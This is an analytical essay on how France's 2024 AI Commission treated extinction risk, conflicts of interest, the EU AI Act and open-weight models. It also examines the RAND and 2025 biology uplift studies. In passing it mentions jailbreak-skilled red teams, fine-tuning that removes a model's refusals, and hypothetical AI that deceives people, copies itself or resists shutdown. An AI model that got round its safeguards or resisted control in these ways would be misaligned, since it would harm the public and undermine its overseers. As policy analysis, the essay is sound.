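If most of the members already shared LeCun's doubts about extinction, he had little need to persuade them. The evidence of their views is patchy, and much of it concerns what AI could do at the time rather than what it might eventually do to humanity.

Two future members, Julia and Mensch, spoke at the same MEDEF gathering where Borne made her promise, on a panel with Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister. According to MEDEF's *Revivez #LaREF23* (2023), Julia said the best definition of AI was a toolbox with many tools, and Mensch said AI could not do everything, although it could read or generate text much better than people. Julia had already written a book, *L'Intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). People who think of AI as a set of tools are unlikely to worry that it will take over,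 but a remark about the limits of AI in 2023 isn't a forecast, and Bengio was alarmed even though he also thought the systems of that year were limited.

Varoquaux's slides are more informative because he was presenting the Commission's analysis, though four months after it had reported. He sorted the risks into three groups. The first came from the imperfections of AI systems and included discrimination and false information. The second came from malicious use and included cyberterrorism and biosecurity. The third was systemic risks, where he listed concentration of power, labour market disruption, weaker cultural diversity, electricity use and, last, "critical emergent behavior". He did not define this term, but researchers generally use "emergent" for abilities or behaviour that appear in a system without anyone having designed them.

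Loss of control could fall under that heading, so Varoquaux had not excluded it. He then gave separate slides to misinformation, privacy, bias, the environmental footprint and the concentration of power, but none to emergent behaviour. Early in the talk, he had compared AI with electricity and cars, inventions that brought progress and new dangers, "some fantasized". LeCun's comparison with turbojets is similar. Varoquaux couldn't cover everything in a short talk about governance, but his choice of topics suggests that loss of control was a low priority for him.

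The co-chairs, Bouverot and Aghion, presented the report to members of parliament in a hearing that lasted an hour and 35 minutes. Bouverot described the Commission's attitude as "reasoned optimism". She said that society had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. This could have led to a discussion of more distant dangers, but her examples were deepfakes, fraud and environmental harm. Aghion described the main fear as mass unemployment, together with the concentration of power and wealth in a few hands.

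One of Aghion's remarks shows how far this was from the debate in Toronto. He told the hearing that AI "can improve itself", which he gave as a reason to see it as an extraordinary tool for research and so for economic growth. He was interested in how this might raise French productivity. Self-improvement is also one of the main reasons some researchers fear losing control of AI, since a system that helps to build its successor might advance faster than people could check it.

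The members of parliament asked about investment, hospitals, semiconductors, rural areas, the French language and whether AI might weaken human intelligence, but nobody asked about extinction or about systems escaping human control. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired the office, had opened by calling for less science fiction and more action. His examples of fantasies about AI were mass unemployment and miraculous growth.

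So the co-chairs and the politicians questioning them could leave extinction out of a long discussion of AI without anyone finding it strange. This suited LeCun's view, though he hadn't brought it about. He had considered the arguments for extinction risk and rejected them, while most of the people in that room gave no sign of having considered them, so their silence was not quite the same as agreeing with him. The positions of Barral, O and several other members on extinction remain unclear, so it would go too far to call the whole Commission sceptical.

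### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics objected to the choice of members as well as to the report. Volunteers from Pause IA, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, published a critique called *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). It objected that employees of Meta, Google and Mistral had helped advise the state on the risks and regulation of their own products, and on how much public money to spend on AI. Pause IA was a party to the dispute, but anyone can check who employed the members.

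Mistral stood to gain from a larger investment fund, more computing power in France and official support for open models. Meta also released open-weight models and had reason to want governments not to restrict them. A finding that AI posed little danger of catastrophe would have helped all three companies by weakening the case for expensive tests or limits on training.

Bouverot replied that most innovation comes from companies. That is a good reason to consult them, and a commission without anyone who had built a large model might have made some basic mistakes. But her reply doesn't explain why company employees needed to be members, since the Commission could consult companies through its hearings, which had room for hundreds of witnesses. Membership also gave those employees a place in the weekly discussions and a say over the recommendations.

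At the parliamentary hearing, she welcomed a new institute for AI and society, founded by the École normale supérieure and Université Paris Dauphine, and stressed its complete independence from the large technology companies. She also said that regulators would need high-quality, independent public research. Independence from the industry would seem to matter for a commission advising the government on regulation too.

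The French Artificial Intelligence Commission said it had chosen its own programme of work and reached its conclusions "independently of the executive and legislative powers". This addresses the suspicion that ministers dictated the report, but not the charge about companies. The Commission's account of its method lists the members by name without their employers, and it describes no declarations of interest and no rule for members to withdraw from discussions that affected their companies. LeCun served in a personal capacity and so did not speak for Meta, but he was still a vice-president there.

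The contents of the report are a better defence of the members. They warned against the dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing and called for stronger competition policy. They wanted developers to be open about the data used to train large models, which the culture industries were demanding and model developers had little reason to welcome. They also proposed that everyone investing in computing power should offer 1% of it to developing countries, which would have required Meta and Google to give up far more than Mistral. If the large American companies had captured the Commission, they gained little from it in these areas. Google also disagreed with Meta and Mistral on some matters, keeping its most capable models closed while they promoted open ones.

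On extreme risk, however, the members' interests did align, and nobody was there to represent the other side. None of the fifteen had a post in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced systems under control and prevent them from causing severe harm. Boujemaa's work on digital trust was perhaps the closest. The Commission charted its members' and rapporteurs' expertise in five categories: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. The scores were all between 22 and 25, which gives an impression of balance, but there was no category for safety.

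This gap seems more serious than the conflict of interest, at least for the question of extinction. If economists and lawyers had replaced every member from Meta, Google and Mistral, the Commission would have been free of the most obvious conflicts but would still have had nobody to explain why Bengio thought a machine might resist being switched off. LeCun's critics could fairly say that the government appointed one of the best-known participants in a scientific dispute and none of his opponents. An opponent might have spoken at one of the 600 hearings, but a witness does not take part in the deliberations that follow.

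### France and the EU AI Act

While the French Commission was meeting, the European Union was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its requirements depended largely on what an AI system is used for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme well, because the company that trains one can't know everything its customers will use it for. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models themselves.

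In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in a paper arguing that the risk lay in applications of AI and not in the underlying technology. The three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and where it fails. LeCun similarly accepted rules for products but objected to rules for research and development.

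Cédric O was the most visible link between this position and the Commission. He had been secretary of state for digital affairs under Macron until 2022. In June 2023 he helped rally European executives behind an open letter against the Parliament's version of the Act. That autumn, while he was advising the government as a member of the Commission and had a financial interest in the outcome of the law, he argued publicly that strict rules for foundation models would endanger European companies such as Mistral.

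It is harder to judge how much difference O, a former French minister, made. He probably had easier access to French officials than most lobbyists, but the French government already wanted to protect Mistral for its own reasons of sovereignty. Germany had its own language-model company, Aleph Alpha, and did not need him to explain what was at stake.

French opinion was also less united than the government's position suggests. The CSNP (2024), a committee of members of parliament and outside experts on digital and postal policy, described a split over European rules between those who wanted very strong protection for individual rights and those who wanted minimal rules that would not hold back innovation and research. Generative AI had sharpened the division. Ten days after Borne installed the AI committee, an alliance of publishers, artists and other cultural businesses wrote to her about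 the EU's AI Act (Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles, *AI ACT*, 2023). The alliance agreed with her that AI would deeply affect society, and asked for a world-class AI that respected copyright. Its concern was with books and music, but this put it on the side of firmer rules.

The opponents of binding rules lost the main argument. On 8 December 2023 negotiators agreed to impose transparency requirements on all developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act uses that term for large-scale harm from highly capable models, a narrower sense than the French Commission's. The negotiators exempted open-weight models from some requirements, but not from the duties on systemic risk.

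The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the day the Commission gave Macron its report. At the OPECST hearing two weeks later, a deputy asked whether the Act might hold France back. Bouverot treated its adoption as settled and said the task now was to apply it as simply and sensibly as possible. The Commission wanted existing regulators to enforce the Act, each in the market it knew best, with shared technical support. It advised against giving all enforcement to a single body, such as a French "AI Safety Office", because it thought this would leave sector regulators with less expertise of their own.

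## What the report says about extinction risk

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission gave human extinction very little space. In a report of about 125 pages, it raised extinction in one sentence of the executive summary and in a three-page chapter called "Should we be afraid of AI?" In a later chapter, it considered whether France should prepare for an AI smarter than people, but did not mention extinction. The introduction lists six of the questions that members debated, including access to data and the place of foreign technology. Extinction is not among the six, but the Commission presented them only as examples.

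Both chapters belong to a part of the report called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", which takes twelve questions that a worried or curious member of the public might ask and gives each a short answer and a few pages of explanation. This format partly explains why the chapters are so brief. But the government had asked the commission for a strategy, and in this part the commission advised it on how seriously to take the warning that Hinton and Bengio had signed.

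### The argument of chapter 1.2

The Commission said that people should not be afraid of AI but should be vigilant, "as with any tool". It wrote that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity". It made the same claim more sharply in the executive summary, contrasting it with "the horror scenarios put forward by some".

The Commission began its explanation with past fears about technology. People once wrongly feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but railways did cause accidents, some of them serious, and the authorities had to respond. In 1900, people worried about electrocution in the street. The Commission concluded that AI also brings real risks, and that the response should be proportionate and should not deprive society of the benefits. It added that there would be many tools with AI in them rather than a single AI, and that a tool for doctors needs different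 precautions from a tool for advertisers.

The Commission then sorted the risks into the three groups that Varoquaux later used in his slides. Risks of imperfection arise because many AI systems work with probabilities and are sometimes wrong, as when ChatGPT gave an American lawyer court cases that did not exist. The Commission expected technical progress to remove some of these faults, and wanted careful evaluation in sensitive areas such as healthcare and law enforcement. Risks of malicious use include disinformation, mass surveillance, cybercrime and biological weapons, and the Commission was fairly reassuring about the last two. Systemic risks affect society or "even" humanity as a whole. In this group the Commission discussed jobs and the concentration of advanced AI in a few hands, which it thought called for a determined industrial and competition policy.

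The report covers existential threats in four sentences at the end of this last group. The Commission wrote that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. Such prospects are "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega" (a French idiom for the whole) of France's approach to AI. But they do "call for vigilance". France therefore needs to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks, and it needs national and international governance to respond to them.

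This is much milder than the phrase about horror scenarios. The Commission did not say that extinction was impossible, and it gave no probability or date. A government could accept all four sentences whether it put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in a thousand or one in five, although it would presumably want very different policies in each case.

### What trains and today's AI can prove

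The history is a fair warning against panic, and the Commission acknowledged that some of the old fears had been justified. But people can't tell AI's real dangers from its imaginary ones by comparing it with earlier technologies. They learned that trains were safe for the eyes by riding in them, and nobody can test a risk of extinction that way. There is also a selection effect, because people can only look back on technologies they survived. The historical record would therefore look reassuring even if some technologies could cause human extinction.

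In its introduction, the Commission drew almost the opposite lesson from the same examples. It asked who could have foreseen, around 1900, how electricity would change the world or how the car would affect the environment, cities and social life. It admitted that it could not predict the future and that some of its proposals would undoubtedly prove wrong. If people tend to miss the largest effects of a technology in its early years, that is a reason to take undemonstrated dangers more seriously.

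The claim about today's AI was correct in March 2024, but it did not contradict the people who were worried. Bengio himself had said that GPT-4 was not dangerous on its own. He was concerned about later systems, and a claim about current ones is weak evidence about those. The claim also has to be rechecked regularly, because the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown quickly since GPT-4.

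The words "let alone" imply that a machine would have to outperform people at everything before it could threaten them, and that even this might not be enough. That assumption deserves more attention than it got, because a system could be dangerous without being better than people at every task. Someone who fears a loss of control would look at a much shorter list of abilities, such as planning, deceiving people, breaking into computers and making copies of itself. A system might acquire those while still being very bad at clearing a table, in which case waiting until it surpassed people at all tasks would mean waiting too long.

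The "alpha and omega" sentence is easier to accept, mainly because it rejects something that hardly anyone had proposed. The signatories of the extinction statement compared the risk with pandemics. No government treats pandemics as the whole of its health policy, but many keep vaccine stocks and laboratories to prepare for them. The Commission could have accepted the statement in full and still devoted most of its report to investment and training.

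The Commission was also less strict with hypothetical benefits than with hypothetical risks. It estimated that AI could raise French GDP by €250 billion to €420 billion by 2034, assuming that AI would lift productivity growth about as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, or as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. It considered the further effect of AI on the production of new ideas "impossible to quantify", but included it in a chart of potential growth. This is a reasonable way to plan for an uncertain future, but the chapter on fear has no comparable scenario in which a risk increases along with the AI abilities that are supposed to produce economic growth.

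A chart in the chapter comes closer to addressing extinction risk than the text does. It lists "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior" among the systemic risks, but the Commission explained neither. A systemic accident might be a failure that spreads because thousands of services depend on the same model. That possibility weakens the argument that AI is just many separate tools, since the Commission's own introduction describes general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and a fault in one could affect doctors and advertisers at the same time.

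Loss of control could count as critical emergent behaviour, as it could in Varoquaux's slides. If so, the Commission had a category for the danger that most worried Bengio, but did not describe that danger, explain how it might arise or suggest how to detect it. This omission matters for the Commission's one practical conclusion. An evaluator can use a list of questions to test what information a model can give about explosives. Testing whether the model would behave differently with more freedom is much harder, and an evaluator who has never heard the argument for that danger may not try.

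### A future with smarter machines

In chapter 1.12, the Commission concluded that France should prepare for an AI smarter than people. It expected machines to surpass humans "in many, many areas". It predicted that models would learn to stick to facts, reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world. More data from sensors and cheaper computing power would drive this progress, probably helped by combining machine learning with the older symbolic approach, in which programmers write explicit rules. By the end of the decade, AI would be assisting people continuously in every task, at work and in private life.

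The Commission expected slower progress with robots. It cited self-driving cars, which companies keep postponing, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is easy for people is often hardest for machines. It noted that some people use the term "general artificial intelligence" for machines that are broadly superior to humans, but that the notion is much debated.

This is a fairly bold forecast for an official report in early 2024. It also undermines much of the reassurance given 32 pages earlier, that no AI can threaten humanity because none yet surpasses people at everything. By that reasoning, the Commission should have reconsidered the threat when it described a future in which machines surpass people at a great many things, but it did not. In its "dystopian future", information bubbles and manipulation weaken democracy, many workers find themselves out of place, and a few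 companies or countries control the best technology and take most of the value. In each case some people use AI to the disadvantage of others or fail to share its benefits, and the machines do nothing their owners didn't intend.

These are serious dangers, and anyone who thinks extinction unlikely could reasonably put them first. But the Commission gave no reason for leaving out loss of control. Its introduction describes AI systems as responding to a given set of objectives and influencing their environment, and Bengio's worry is based on those two properties. A system with the wrong objective and a lot of influence is a problem even if its owner is democratic and generous.

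The Commission's confidence seems to rest on its view that improvement would "in all likelihood" be gradual and that superiority would not be sudden, but it offered no evidence for this. Gradual progress would help by giving institutions time to notice problems. How much time depends on the speed, and the Commission expected deep changes within about six years. It also thought that AI might speed up scientific research, such as the search for new proteins and materials. If that extends to research on AI, as Aghion's remark about self-improvement implies, there would be less time for warnings. The Commission did not consider this, although it did recommend continuous work on anticipating AI's effects, and reviewing its measures once or even twice a year if innovation stayed very fast.

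### Sixty signatories and a majority for a pause

The Commission confused the extinction statement with the pause letter and also counted only 60 signatories, far too few for either document. The low number makes them sound like a small circle of alarmed celebrities. It would have been harder to dismiss several hundred signatories, including the heads of the leading laboratories, with the joke that follows, that the extinction of mankind is "no mean feat".

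The Commission cited opinion polls in which, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, 77% of French people considered AI a real revolution, but 68% thought its development should be paused. Support for a pause was higher in China, at 79%, and in the United States, at 74%.

The French figures come from two Ipsos polls. The 77% comes from a poll of 1,000 adults in October and November 2023 for the technology services company Sopra Steria. The figures on a pause come from a poll of 19,000 members of the public in 15 countries in May and June of that year for the insurer AXA. The 68% therefore dates from about six months after ChatGPT's launch, not a year. The timing may matter, because the AXA poll took place within weeks of the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement, when the dangers of AI were unusually prominent in the news. The two polls also cannot show how many people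 held both opinions.

The wish for a pause also doesn't show what people feared. Some respondents may have been thinking of extinction and others of their jobs or their children's homework. Still, more than two-thirds of the public favoured a pause, and none of the Commission's six main lines of action addressed that. The Commission cited the figure to show that people are both fascinated and frightened by AI, then noted that earlier technologies had also aroused fears. Its first recommendation was to help people become familiar with AI through public debates and experiments, including "AI cafés". In principle, people at those debates could decide that AI should develop more slowly. But the Commission also warned of "mass rejection" if the technology failed to give citizens and workers more power, which suggests that it saw public reluctance mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

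A later poll found that the reluctance persisted. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, published by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that only 8% of respondents wanted AI to develop faster in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it for a time. Asked what should come first, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. OpinionWay carried out the survey for CeSIA, which has a clear interest in the result. The drop from 68% to 42% doesn't show that support for a pause fell, because the questions differed and respondents may have had milder options. It is safer to conclude that few respondents were enthusiastic about a race.

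### The seven criticisms in the counter-report

Pause IA's volunteers, who wrote the critique of the Commission mentioned earlier, also prepared an English summary under the title *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*. It is an unfinished draft, with blanks where the numbers of supporting experts and organisations should go, so it is better evidence of their case than of who stood behind it. They accused the Commission of:

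1. ignoring the warnings of most AI experts without justification;
2. failing to anticipate how AI would develop in the short term;
3. leaving out the scientific field of AI safety completely;
4. distorting data to support an overly optimistic view;
5. systematically playing down risks, especially to jobs and cybersecurity;
6. failing to apply the precautionary principle to possible catastrophes;
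7. showing less rigour than similar reports from other countries.

The charge about experts is partly right. Chapter 1.2 has four footnotes: the misidentified letter, the two polls and a study of biological attacks. None leads to an argument for or against the idea that people could lose control of AI, and the Commission did not name or answer anyone who held it. But the draft is inconsistent about who these experts were. The volunteers refer to "a significant portion" of AI experts in one sentence, a majority of AI safety experts in the next, and a majority of all AI experts in the numbered list. People who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so the views of safety specialists can't be taken as those of the whole profession. It is also wrong to say that the Commission gave no justification, because it did give a weak one.

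The volunteers also wrote that the Commission judged risks only by past abilities, as if progress were about to stop. But Chapter 1.12 forecasts rapid progress over months, years and decades. The fault is that the Commission used this forecast to discuss prosperity and personal assistants, but relied on a snapshot of current systems when it discussed extinction in a different chapter.

The Commission addressed some of AI safety, so the claim that it left the subject out completely is too strong. It wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, recommended that outsiders be able to inspect open ones, and proposed an international body with binding standards. It also cited a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers to see what a system would help them do. *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, a paper published by the think tank Institut Montaigne in January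 2024, had already argued for a French AI authority. But evaluation is only part of the field. Testing may reveal that a model deceives its users without revealing how to train one that doesn't. The two chapters contain nothing about research on that problem, so the critics' claim is right about that part of the field.

The volunteers supported the charge of distortion mainly with the chapter on employment, in which they said the Commission had openly manipulated data. The Commission had found that companies adopting AI tended to gain jobs, and it expected the effect on national employment to be favourable too. That inference is questionable, because a company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then lay people off. The Commission was overconfident, but that does not amount to manipulation, and the volunteers offered no evidence of intent. The errors in the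 chapter on fear also look like carelessness, since anyone who clicks on a wrong footnote can see the mistake.

The critics reasonably complained that the report played down the risk of cybercrime, which the chapter covers in two sentences. The Commission did add the condition that defenders must also adopt the technology. The volunteers' example was that AI already beat 88% of human hackers in certain competitions. That result shows AI had real hacking ability, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

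France's Environmental Charter, part of the constitution since 2005, applies the precautionary principle when damage to the environment is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible. The authorities must then assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage. The Charter does not cover AI as such, so the Commission broke no legal duty, but the comparison is useful because human extinction would be about as serious and irreversible as damage can get. By calling for evaluation, the Commission accepted the duty to assess. In these chapters, however, it proposed no provisional measures, such as notifying the government before training a model above a certain size. This omission seems to me the critics' best point, because it doesn't depend on how many experts agree with them. The danger only has to be plausible, and the Commission conceded that it was when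 it called for vigilance.

The last charge is hard to judge because the summary does not name the foreign reports it refers to. A scientific review of AI risks and a national investment plan have different purposes and would naturally give different amounts of space to extinction, but a plan can still cite its sources correctly.

The volunteers blamed these failings mostly on the Commission's composition, which they wanted to change. They also asked for urgent consultation with safety experts, an addendum on the neglected risks and an informed public debate. The addendum was the most practical request, because a few pages by someone with the opposing view would have taken very little effort and fixed much of the problem.

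### How close the text comes to LeCun's position

The table compares LeCun's public statements from 2023 and early 2024 with the two chapters and the executive summary.

| Question | LeCun | The Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Could current systems end humanity? | No | No |
| Will machines surpass people? | Yes, eventually in every domain | Yes, in "many, many areas" |
| Will it happen suddenly? | No, step by step | No, in all likelihood gradually |
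| What will bring progress? | Systems that plan with a learned model of the world | More data and computing power, probably with some hand-written rules |
| Are language models a dead end? | Yes, on the way to human-level AI | Not stated; generative AI is central to the economic plan |
| Will advanced machines stay under control? | Yes, through built-in objectives and guardrails | Not discussed |
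| How likely is extinction? | About as unlikely as an asteroid wiping out humanity | Hypothetical, may never happen, calls for vigilance |
| Is concentrated power a danger? | Yes, much bigger than any other | Yes, a major systemic risk |

The Commission's views overlap considerably with LeCun's. Both considered the danger distant, expected gradual progress and worried about a few companies controlling the technology. The Commission compared AI with trains and electricity, much as LeCun compared it with turbojets, and its remarks about robots and self-driving cars resemble his examples of the child clearing a table and the teenager learning to drive. But these opinions were common in 2024. Moravec made his observation in the 1980s, and an economist who had never met LeCun could easily have compared AI with electricity.

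LeCun's more distinctive ideas are missing from the report. The Commission did not argue that machines would lack any wish to dominate or that language models were doomed, and it did not mention objective-driven AI. It suggested that progress would probably involve the symbolic approach, whereas in LeCun's design the machine learns its model of the world. He is unlikely to have left all this out if he wrote the chapters alone. He might still have persuaded his colleagues of his conclusion without interesting them in his reasons.

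The most puzzling difference between LeCun and the Commission is in how they treat control. LeCun's design was untested, but it was at least a proposal for keeping advanced machines safe. The Commission offered the same reassurance without the engineering that was supposed to justify it. Because LeCun was a member, it could have asked him to explain his design in a page and someone like Bengio to reply. The French government could then have evaluated the design as well as the models.

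## What the report says about open models

The Commission favoured open models, partly because outsiders can evaluate a model only if they have access to it. In a three-page chapter called "Should AI remain in the hands of a few players?", the Commission wrote that it "cannot be a good thing" for only a few companies to master AI. It argued that an open ecosystem would bring transparency, more variety and more competition, "without causing specific risks".

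The Commission acknowledged that openness lets more people contribute but reduces control over the technology and makes misuse more likely. It also accepted that the dangers of AI might justify more caution than open-source email software had needed.

### Degrees of openness

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission described openness as a gradient. The table arranges its examples from the most closed to the most open.

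| What outsiders get | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the company's online service | Send requests and build products, under the company's rules | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| The weights, under a licence with conditions | Run and adapt their own copy, within the licence | Meta's Llama 2, which services with over 700 million users can't freely use |
| The code and weights, under a permissive licence | Reuse, adapt and share the model | None given |
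| Also the training data, methods and tools | Inspect the model properly and change it knowing how it was made | None given |

The Commission said that Meta and Mistral had opened their models only partially. Anyone could run these models, but without the training data it was hard to find out why they behaved as they did. The benefits the Commission expected from inspection therefore required more openness than its two best-known examples offered.

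Even partial openness helps auditors, as American civil society groups argued in the *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), sent to a US government agency that was studying open models. They cited research showing that auditors who have a model's weights can attack it harder, interpret it more thoroughly and try retraining it. But a company can give auditors the weights without releasing them to everyone. The best argument for public release is that a company may choose friendly auditors, while releasing the weights also lets critics it would never have invited examine the model.

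The Commission also expected several economic benefits. Users could adapt open models to their own needs, and would save energy because they would not each have to train a model from scratch. New companies could enter the market more easily. The Commission cited a study which found that countries contributing more to open-source software create more and better start-ups. But the study concerns ordinary software, which a few people can write on laptops. A start-up that builds on free weights avoids the high cost of training a large model, but it depends on a richer company continuing to give them away.

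Open weights also leave much of the AI industry concentrated in a few companies. In a later chapter, the Commission noted that one company dominated the design of the chips used to train large models, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. Many users of an open model would still rent computing power from these three companies.

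In Recommendation 4, the Commission called for an international strategy to support open AI, including third parties' ability to inspect and evaluate systems. It put the cost over five years at zero. Some of what it wanted is cheap, such as making clear in law that a volunteer who contributes to a model isn't liable for how a company uses it. Collecting good data, adapting models to rare languages and paying inspectors all cost money. The inspectors might have been paid from the €15 million that a separate recommendation allocated to evaluation, but the Commission did not say so.

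### The RAND study

The Commission's main finding was that open models do not pose "any significant additional risk" compared with closed ones. It said there was no evidence of a greater risk in biology or cybersecurity. It cited no study on cybersecurity and one on biology, from the American research institute RAND. The Commission concluded from the RAND study that a model does not seem to help anyone produce a biological weapon more than a search engine would.

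Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked researchers to play attackers. The 12 main teams of three people were divided among four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

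Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores as

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other. A plan scoring 9 and 1 would get 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a language model averaged 3.30. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score the researchers classed as satisfactory.

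This is useful evidence that the chatbots of 2023 had not put biological weapons within everyone's reach. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because the study compared four teams with eight. By my rough calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams also mattered more than access to a model. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biology mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. Fewer experts scored that team's plan, and they did so without the joint discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

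The Commission used the result as evidence about whether a model would help someone produce a weapon, but the researchers could not show this because they studied planning, not laboratory work. They also said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Five days after the Commission reported, Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the findings "should not be considered conclusive", given the limits of the study and of a similar experiment. The Commission could not have seen this article, but RAND's own list of limitations was already available.

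A more basic problem was that the researchers compared language models with the internet, while the Commission needed a comparison of open models with closed ones for this chapter. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. Someone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, so the same model might have been more helpful if it had been open. The other model answered more freely, but its teams did slightly worse than those with only the internet, which suggests that refusals were not the main obstacle in 2023. The models probably lacked the knowledge to make much difference. If so, open and closed models were equally harmless for this purpose, but only until they improved.

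### The cost of disinformation

The Commission named two harms that open models make easier: creating sexual or other images of people without their consent, and producing disinformation, which it said open models make 70% cheaper. The 70% figure comes from Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, but the Commission misstated his finding. Musser estimated savings of "up to 70%" for a highly reliable model. He based the estimate on a mathematical model of costs, not on observing propagandists, and it applied to language models in general, open or closed.

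Musser assumed that a person would check each post before publishing it. If c is the cost of having someone write a post, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, m is the cost of running the model and p is the share of its posts that are good enough, then

cost per usable post = (c/α + m) / p

Musser estimated c at about 44 cents from reports on the pay and workload of Russian propagandists, while m was about one cent. Suppose that checking is four times faster than writing. If nine in ten posts are usable, each usable post costs about 13 cents, a saving of 70%. If only one in four is usable, the cost rises to 48 cents, slightly more than hiring writers. The calculation covers only the writing. Running fake accounts and getting people to read the posts may cost more.

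The Commission attributed the whole saving to open models, which made them look worse than the evidence justified. The mistake worked against the Commission's own argument, so it looks like carelessness rather than bias.

A company that runs a closed model can raise propagandists' costs by watching for them and shutting down their accounts. Musser also found that this has much less effect once they can switch to an open model. The Commission could have used this finding to support its reply that restricting the development of open models would not reduce the risk, because suitable models were already in wide circulation. But the finding also shows that open release weakens the controls on closed models.

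The reply is persuasive only for abilities that have already spread. Banning new text generators in 2024, for example, would not have removed the 2023 ones from the internet. But the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk are those that no open model has yet.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The Commission also pointed out that people can get round the safeguards of closed models. It cited a policy brief on fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through their online services, and customers can use this to weaken the safeguards. One of the RAND teams found its model "really hard to jailbreak", while another could easily get round the safeguards of the other model.

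So closed models are not secure, and a fair comparison has to account for this. But a company that discovers the problem can still check what customers use for fine-tuning, close their accounts, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

Suppose two equally capable models come out on the same day, one open and one closed, and neither seems dangerous. Six months later, someone finds a way to make both give serious help with an attack. The closed model's developer can respond within days, but copies of the open model will remain usable for as long as anyone keeps them. The open model is now more dangerous, even though both carried the same risk at release. Such discoveries are likely enough to matter, because people keep finding new ways to combine old models with better tools.

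The Commission compared open models with open-source software such as Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Open code has a good security record, partly because many people can find and fix its faults. But server owners install security updates to protect themselves, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has every reason to refuse an update that would prevent it. The community can still help by building better defences, which, as the Commission rightly said, both open and closed models would require.

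A stronger practical argument for the Commission's position is that if France alone had held back, it would have given up the benefits of openness while attackers downloaded a Chinese model. The Commission noted that Alibaba and the start-up 01.AI were publishing their models in China. This argument is a good reason for countries to act together, and would also justify treating unusually capable models differently from the rest. The Commission proposed no test that a model should pass before its developer released the weights. LeCun had been more cautious before the US Senate, where he accepted that some models should not be open.

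### A laboratory trial with later models

Two years after RAND's study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment that tested practical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy research. A random half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

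The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people who had them, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. With so few successes, the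 trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on its main measure.

The trial used closed models, but it also tells us something about open ones because the companies' safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, were switched off. The participants therefore had something closer to a model whose weights are public, although the models may still have refused some requests because of their training. The result supports the Commission's view that access to a model did not turn a beginner into a virologist, and the models tested were much better than those of 2023. The trial doesn't cover people who already have laboratory skills, or the more capable models released since. The researchers warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

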